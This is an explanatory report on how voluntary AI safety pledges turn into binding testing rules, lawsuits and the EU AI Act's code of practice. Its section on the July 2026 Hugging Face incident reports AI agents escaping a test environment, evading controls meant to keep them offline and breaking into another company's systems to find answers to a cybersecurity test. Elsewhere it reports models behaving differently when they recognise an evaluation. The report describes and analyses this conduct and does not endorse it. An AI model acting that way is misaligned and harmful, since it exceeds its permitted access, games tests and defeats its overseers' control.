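# How international AI safety commitments become binding testing rules and developer guidance

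## What the international commitments say and what makes a rule binding

International AI safety commitments are public promises by governments or companies to test the most capable AI models for severe dangers and to keep those dangers within limits. The texts that set the pattern are the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration, both from 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. All three are voluntary, so no court can enforce them and no authority can fine a company simply for ignoring them. Legislatures in the European Union, South Korea and several US states have since passed laws on the same subject, while other governments have preferred to test models by agreement with the companies that make them. A promise to "assess risks" must be made more specific before an engineer can know which test to run, and that test must then become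 a legal requirement before anyone can punish the company for not running it.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions. A law that listed frontier models by name would soon be out of date because more capable models keep being released, so legislators have mostly used training compute instead. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and the totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. A compute threshold is a total above which a legal duty applies. Developers can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, which makes it convenient, but two models with the same total may differ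 a good deal in what they can do.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or likely impact, before or after release. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and adapt as they go. A developer may set a capability threshold beforehand, which is a level of dangerous ability that will oblige it to add safeguards or stop. It publishes these decisions and its testing plans in a document called a safety framework.

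Promises with no legal penalty of their own are soft law. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines soft law as setting "substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". A binding rule is a duty that a court or public authority can enforce against whoever breaks it.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) splits the hardness of an international agreement into obligation (whether the text legally binds the parties), precision (whether it says unambiguously what they must do) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree, and a text can have plenty of one and none of another. The paper is about agreements between states, but the same questions work for promises by companies. It also distinguishes precision from strictness. An instruction to "drive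 slowly" may slow a driver more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if the driver would have done 50 anyway. But if nobody else interprets "slowly", the driver decides what it means.

### Hiroshima and Bletchley

In October 2023 the G7 issued a code of conduct with eleven actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI, including companies, universities and public bodies. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, calls for internal and independent external tests at several points in a system's life, especially before release. The dangers it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and societal harms such as discrimination and disinformation. It also calls on developers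 to publish a report for every significant new release, with details of their evaluations and the results of red-teaming.

The code is much vaguer about what should follow from a bad result. It tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but doesn't define "substantial". The G7 presented the code's actions as interim steps while governments worked out more lasting rules, and promised to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations took those actions. A public reporting scheme followed. At least 20 developers have filed reports under it, according to Bengio and colleagues, though filing, like following the code, is voluntary.

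Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. It is mostly addressed to governments. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets them an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and making policies in their own countries, including metrics and tools for testing, while accepting that national approaches may differ. One paragraph says that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and the governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The declaration does not specify any tests or give developers a deadline. The institutions that grew up around the summit did more practical work. In a statement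 to the UK Parliament, ministers reported that they had launched an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to build the state's own capacity to test models.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text of May 2024 is the one in which companies make the commitments themselves. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By November 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not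 kept their commitment to publish.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in the online archive AGORA, groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Most of the substance is under the first, that companies identify, assess and manage risks. The companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They will say how they plan to keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting the files that hold an unreleased model. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

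The next outcome, accountability, amounts to a promise to keep the earlier promises and to assign internal roles and enough resources to do so. The last outcome, transparency, commits companies to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

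The promise to stop is the strongest commitment in the document, but its value depends on who sets the threshold, and the company sets its own. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, but it makes the final decision and judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. The document mentions outside evaluators in several places but gives them no power. Signatories affirm external red-teaming as a current best practice that they will implement, and their risk assessments "should consider" outside results as appropriate. The document doesn't specify how much time or model access outside testers get. Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders take part.

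By the measures in *The Concept of Legalization*, the Seoul text creates no legal obligation, delegates no authority and is more precise in some places than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly criticizes voluntary commitments in general because the laboratories define the risks, select the criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. The Seoul text explicitly allows for revision if a company publishes the change and its reasons.

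Still, the text contains provisions that later law could build on. It says that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which rules out thresholds too vague to check. It also says that thresholds should align with international agreements that bind a company's home government, so a future treaty could affect them. And outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Some of those who welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement saw them as a beginning. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, wrote that they helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Governments have continued to issue texts without penalties, most recently *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland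 published in September 2026, and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November.

### The steps from pledge to sanction

A company might promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, such as the risk that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. As a **pledge**, this promise creates a public expectation. Host governments and company executives agree on the wording, and a company that breaks the promise mainly risks embarrassment.

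The **company framework** fills in the details of a pledge, and the company alone decides which dangers to test for and what result would change its plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates models, lists the usual elements, including conditions for halting deployment or development, a timetable for evaluations, and an intention to bring out the model's full capabilities during testing. Frameworks with the same starting point can still differ widely. Among those that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, Meta's ruled out release at a "high" level of risk and called for development to stop at a "critical" one, while xAI's tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power. Some frameworks also predate the pledge.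 *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

A **statute** adds a legal obligation. The legislature decides whom the duty covers, often with a compute threshold, which authority supervises compliance, and how much to leave to the companies. It can require developers to assess biological risk, or only to publish a framework and follow it, in which case the developer still chooses the risk threshold. Statutes often draw on earlier soft law. Marco Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the transparency and accountability duties in the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. But not every statute compels companies to act. Japan's 2025 AI act encourages businesses to cooperate and, as Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI governance really soft* points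 out, imposes no penalty on those that do not.

Statutes about a fast-moving technology tend to be general, and a **decree or code** adds the detail. A decree is rules that a government issues under powers the statute gives it, and it binds companies as the statute does. A code of practice is voluntary to sign and describes one accepted way to meet the legal duty. A company that doesn't sign still has the duty and must show that it complies in some other way. Regulators usually oversee the drafting of a code, and experts and the companies take part.

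Even a detailed code may require an evaluation of biological risk without specifying which evaluation counts. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. Two developers could therefore obey the same rule and learn different things about similar models. A **specified test**, which a standards body, government institute or regulator may write, reduces these differences. **Guidance** is weaker because it is not binding, but it indicates what the authority expects to accept. Regulatory clarity is how well a developer can tell in advance what a rule requires. It is separate from strictness, since a lenient rule can still be unclear.

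An authority that sees only what a company chooses to publish cannot tell whether the company ran the test properly. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited information about how developers test their models. In the next step, the company therefore **hands over evidence**, which may be results, incident reports, or access to the model so that somebody else can repeat the work. The statute or an agreement sets the minimum, and the authority decides what more to ask for within its powers. The last step is the **sanction**, which an authority or a court decides and which may be a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

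In practice, a voluntary framework can become binding without going through every step. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes a voluntary cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around its categories. In 2017, an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and an agency that did badly risked its technology budget. Congress never made the framework mandatory, but the executive could penalize agencies through money it already controlled. The framework remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure.

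Liu compares the cybersecurity case with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary blueprint that the Obama administration published in 2012 and meant to turn into law. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. Industry called the draft excessive, privacy advocates said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. The government had no budget or contracts it could use to press private companies on privacy, so the blueprint depended on Congress passing the statute. Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because the federal government buys so much of it. That seems right for the systems the government buys, but it is less clear that a purchasing rule would reach a model that a company develops and sells to everybody else.

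Governments now use several routes from promise to rule, and these lean on different steps:

- **Existing law.** An authority or a court can hold a company to its public promises under laws that predate frontier AI, such as consumer protection law.
- **A statute with a code of practice.** The European Union wrote the duty into law and left a code to describe how developers can meet it.
- **A statute that binds companies to their own frameworks.** California and other US states have done this.
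- **Government testing by agreement.** The United Kingdom does this through AISI, and the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. They obtain evidence without first having to legislate.
- **Decrees with guidance.** South Korea passed a general statute and put much of the working detail into these.

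## How far voluntary commitments hold, and how existing law can enforce them

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The three-page document listed eight commitments. Companies would have their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and pay outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they would keep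 these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what all sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024.

### What the companies could show

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. A company scored one on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero if the search found insufficient evidence. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 363 of them (about three quarters), and settled the others with the rest of the team. Much of the disagreement came from vague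 wording in the commitments, such as "advance privacy", which doesn't make clear what a company must do.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a good part of the score reflects what companies were already doing.

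Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none met all three indicators. Some silence is reasonable, since detailing a company's defences would help a thief. Silence is harder to excuse on payments for reporting flaws, where the average was 34%, because such a scheme only works if outsiders know about it. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated content, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points anyway.

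A study of public disclosures can understate or overstate what companies have done. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. A score of one may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did other things that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't separate the effect of the pledge from that of the market. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would want to do even without a pledge.

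But it does show that the public could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. That matters because the main penalty for breaking the pledge is embarrassment, and the public has to know about a failure for that to work.

### Published and rewritten frameworks

The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a company has either published one or it hasn't. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by November 2025, nine months after the original deadline.

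Counting how many set usable thresholds is much harder. An outsider can check xAI's benchmark scores, but they may be a poor guide to real danger. Meta's risk levels are closer to the harms people worry about, but Meta decides when a model has reached them. At most twelve have usable thresholds, and the true number depends on how much judgement we are willing to leave to the company.

A company can publish a clear promise and later withdraw it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the template for many later frameworks. It tied safeguards to levels of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company published a third version without that unilateral promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a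 public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also cited slow government action, the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, and security measures that no company could achieve alone. These are serious reasons, though the argument about competition could already have been made in 2023. A promise to pause is easy to keep until a company's models approach the threshold, and the Seoul text still allows the company to rewrite the promise at that point.

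### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and OpenAI was testing how well these could hack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

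The White House and Seoul commitments put most of their weight on testing models before release. Here the harm came from such a test, so a developer could keep its promise to look for dangerous abilities and still do this kind of damage. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", but both OpenAI and California place the agents in internal testing.)

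Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, saying it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They demanded that it preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CNBC, cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Bonta, who had opened an investigation in September, sued on 16 November.

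OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to Bonta's suit by arguing that the state had singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The claims against OpenAI are still allegations, but they show what a plaintiff has to prove when no statute on frontier models covers the conduct.

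### Laws against deceptive claims

Bonta and LASST both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power over deceptive practices nationally.

To win on deception, an attorney general must show that the company made a statement likely to mislead the public, but not that any particular person believed it and lost money. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already got out, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told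 investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

These statements could help a claimant because they describe the present. A court can compare "we monitor our tests constantly" with the monitoring records. A promise to assess risks "as appropriate" is much harder to check, and courts generally treat vague boasts about safety as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. A company that breaks a promise about the future hasn't necessarily deceived anybody, since it may have meant to keep the promise when it made it. The claimant has to show that it didn't, which usually takes internal documents. A state has an advantage because it can demand such documents through an investigative subpoena, and Bonta had already served one on OpenAI at the end of September.

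Laws against deception are most useful for enforcing precise commitments and can do very little about vague ones, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments or none. These laws also do little to stop a company from openly revising a commitment. If Anthropic announces that it no longer promises to pause, people can't easily claim they were misled about its plans from then on.

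The size of the penalty is uncertain too. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court treated the gap between 80 and 27 incidents as 53 violations, each defendant would owe $132,500, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each person who saw a misleading statement as a violation, the total could be enormous. Bonta has also asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and those orders may matter more than the penalty.

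### Unlawful and unfair practices

LASST relies on the other parts of the same law. The "unlawful" part lets a claimant sue over a violation of another statute, in this case California's anti-hacking act. This claim is difficult because the act punishes people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission, and no OpenAI employee appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that the agents themselves knew, and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence, it cites OpenAI's decision to run the tests without the classifiers that normally stop high-risk hacking, and to give the agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

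A recent California law, AB 316, helps LASST with part of this. It stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own. LASST must still persuade the court that the company, through its staff or its software, had the knowledge that the anti-hacking act requires. A court might well reject the idea that software "knows" it lacks permission, in which case the claim would depend on what the staff knew or chose not to find out.

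The unfairness argument is simpler. LASST contends that OpenAI puts the burden of its unsafe decisions on other people, who have to defend themselves against its agents. This avoids the question of knowledge, but "unfair" is a loose standard that gives a judge a lot of room to disagree.

Private claimants must also have lost money or property because of the practice. The agents didn't break into LASST, but the group argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2023, when a medical association sued the insurer Aetna, so long as the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit. Even a successful private claimant can't collect damages under this law, and LASST doesn't ask for any. It wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents.

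An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. In November four advocacy groups sued several AI companies together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers. The groups allege that several of these companies were investigating thousands of attacks and other events in which models acted without human control. If a court agreed to hear these claims together, it would come close to regulating an industry, with far less technical help than a regulator has.

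### Securities law

Investors can sue when a company misleads them about its safety practices. In the United States, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would care about, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that they lost money when the truth came out. For the shares of a large listed company, courts often presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects public statements. Securities law is therefore a realistic threat to companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. It covers statements in annual reports and investor presentations as well as in safety frameworks.

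Securities fraud law protects investors, however, which makes it a poor fit if the aim is public safety. Hugging Face couldn't sue for securities fraud as the victim of an attack, and neither could its customers. Shareholders wouldn't have a claim either if a company broke a safety promise and its share price went up. US law also protects many predictions and plans that come with meaningful warnings, so a listed developer can keep its ambitious safety goals and add a paragraph on how it might fail to meet them. Neither LASST nor Bonta has pleaded securities fraud.

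### Negligence and public nuisance

A claimant can sue a company for negligence even if it made no promise. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this caused them harm of a kind the law compensates. Pledges can help show what a reasonably careful company would have done. For example, the Seoul signatories affirm that outside red-teaming is a best practice, and a claimant can cite that document in court against a developer that skipped it.

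Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, Pusateri's point that every major laboratory faces this challenge would not excuse OpenAI, though it might help the company in practice. If nobody in the industry knows how to contain such agents reliably, a claimant will struggle to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, other than not running the test. Bonta's allegations about ignored warning signs would help a claimant here, because monitoring one's own test environment is an ordinary precaution.

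Someone who has suffered the right kind of harm also has to sue. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate, but it is not a party to LASST's case. Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion may count as one. When the harm is physical, the usual difficulty is proving causation. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over suicides, a mass shooting and other harms linked to ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence and strict liability among the ten counts. In such cases a person's own actions come between the model and the harm, so OpenAI can argue that those actions were the real cause.

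Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. The state can ask a court to end a nuisance before anyone is hurt, so this claim suits a risk like this one much better than negligence, which normally requires harm to have already occurred. But the known victims of the July attack are a company and some of its customers, and Bonta has to convince the court that OpenAI's way of testing threatens the public at large. He argues that it could put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk.

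### Contract

A contract is the most direct way to make a promise binding. To enforce one, a claimant must show that both sides meant the agreement to be legally binding, that each gave something in exchange, and that the other side breached it. The White House and Seoul commitments fail this test because the companies called them voluntary and the governments gave nothing definite in return. American courts will sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result, but it is hard to think of anyone who changed their plans because a company promised to consider outside evaluations.

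A government can insist on a binding agreement when a company needs something from it. In 2025, OpenAI needed clearance from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure. Bonta signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on POLITICO's reporting. Such an agreement looks like the most direct way to make a safety promise enforceable in court, but Bonta brought the November suit under the unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than for breach of the agreement. OpenAI may have done everything the agreement literally required, since a company can have a committee review each model and still lose control of a test.

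Contracts also bind only the parties to them. A member of the public usually can't enforce an agreement between a state and a company unless both parties meant to give outsiders that right. California's opportunity depended on one company's wish to restructure, which doesn't give any government leverage over other developers.

### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Defenders of voluntary commitments see them as a stage on the way to law. The White House text supports this view, because the companies promised to follow it only until regulation took effect. Pledges let companies try different methods before a legislature requires one, and the results can help lawmakers draft the law. California's SB 53, for example, now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that the Seoul signatories had promised.

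The opposing view is that a pledge reduces the pressure for further action. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary laboratory commitments as the weakest, but treats them as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. The White House was still collecting voluntary commitments more than three years after its first, with a Joint Commitment in September 2026.

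The record doesn't show that pledges delay legislation. Evidence of that would be a legislature that was ready to act but held back because companies had promised to behave, and slow lawmaking has many other explanations. But the record also gives little reason to expect pledges to become law by themselves. Mostly the same companies made similar promises to everyone, and the results differed because of what governments did next: California legislated, while the White House asked for another pledge.

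Governments also cannot wait indefinitely to legislate. Anthropic gave slow government action and unrestrained competitors as reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause. If other companies reason the same way, they will drop their most demanding promises first, and a legislature that acts late will have weaker frameworks to write into law.

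## The European Union: a legal duty filled in by a code of practice

EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced the Seoul commitments, so many large developers took on a legal duty and a voluntary promise on the same subject almost at once. Most of the act is about particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one short chapter covers general-purpose models whatever people use them for. That chapter's duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions special rules for models already on the market by then, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply.

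### The duties in the act

The act sorts models mainly by training compute. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

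The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers must also give usable information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Those who release a model openly, with its weights, don't have to keep the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

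Article 55 places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware.

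These duties are fully binding, but they take up less than a page and are too general for a safety team to plan its work from. The article doesn't name any protocols, set a limit on acceptable risk, or specify how long an "undue delay" is. Article 56 leaves that detail to a code of practice.

### What signing the code does

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a much longer chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

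Article 53 allows developers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Developers who follow neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The fines are for breaking the act, so a company can refuse to sign the code without breaking the law, and a signatory that departs from the code hasn't automatically broken the law. Signing mostly gives a company predictability, because the AI Office checks it against a text that both sides know. A company outside the code has to devise its own method and persuade the regulator that it is good enough. The act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

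A harmonised standard would give a developer more legal protection than the code does. It creates a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to show that a company following the standard had still broken the law. The act gives this effect only to standards, though commentators sometimes attribute it to the code. There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet, so the code is being used in the meantime.

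### From framework to incident report

To see how the safety and security chapter works, suppose a company is using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the compute threshold. Within another four weeks it must have a safety framework. Having such a framework was the central promise made in Seoul, but here the company must also give it to the AI Office without redactions, reassess it at least once a year, and estimate when its future models will reach higher levels of risk.

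Next, the company identifies the risks. The Seoul text left the choice of severe risks to the companies, but the code requires every signatory to examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

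For each of the four fixed risks, the company must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based at least partly on what the model can do. For biological risk, a low tier might be a model that can explain textbook microbiology, and a higher tier a model that can guide a novice through the steps where most people fail. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so that the company decides in advance what it will do when the model reaches that tier. The company must also say which tiers are acceptable and why, and allow a margin for error in its tests. The company still sets these thresholds itself, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to justify them to a regulator.

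The code requires testers to try to bring out everything the model can do, with about as much effort as a realistic attacker would use, because a weak test can miss dangerous capabilities. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is generous, since few people can run a serious test of biological risk and a company may judge those few unqualified. Even so, the code goes well beyond the Seoul commitments, which did not require outside evaluators.

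The company may continue development and release only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. Anthropic signed the code, so it remains committed to something like the promise to pause that it has since dropped from its own policy. It could change its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

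A company must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report contains the test results, the safeguards, the outside evaluators' reports and the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Seoul companies had promised to publish the framework itself, so outside researchers could learn less under the code than under the Seoul commitments, even though regulators learn more.

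After release, the company must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which the Seoul commitments did not have. These deadlines are the clearest case of the code making a vague legal phrase specific. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An early report can be incomplete, and the company fills in the rest later.

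### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It included none of the big Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The Commission's summer 2026 FAQ, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed.

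Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only part of the code, saying the rest would harm innovation and singling out the copyright provisions as overreach. Google signed but warned that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

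Meta has a point that the code goes further than the act. Article 55 requires evaluations but doesn't say that outsiders must conduct them, and it sets no two-day deadline. But a code that only repeated the act would be useless, and the act does call for methods that reflect the state of the art. Refusing to sign also leaves Meta with the same legal duty. The main disadvantage of refusing is that Meta can't know beforehand whether the Commission will accept tests by its own staff as adequate.

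### Did the companies write their own rules?

The AI Office invited developers to help draft the code, as the act allows. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that this gave large companies privileged access.

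The Commission presents the code as the work of the independent experts. The companies' complaints give this some support, since Meta would be unlikely to reject a text it had dictated. But the complaints aren't conclusive, because a company can win several concessions and still dislike the result. The people who know the most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that the code regulates, so leaving them out would have made the process more independent but probably made the tests worse.

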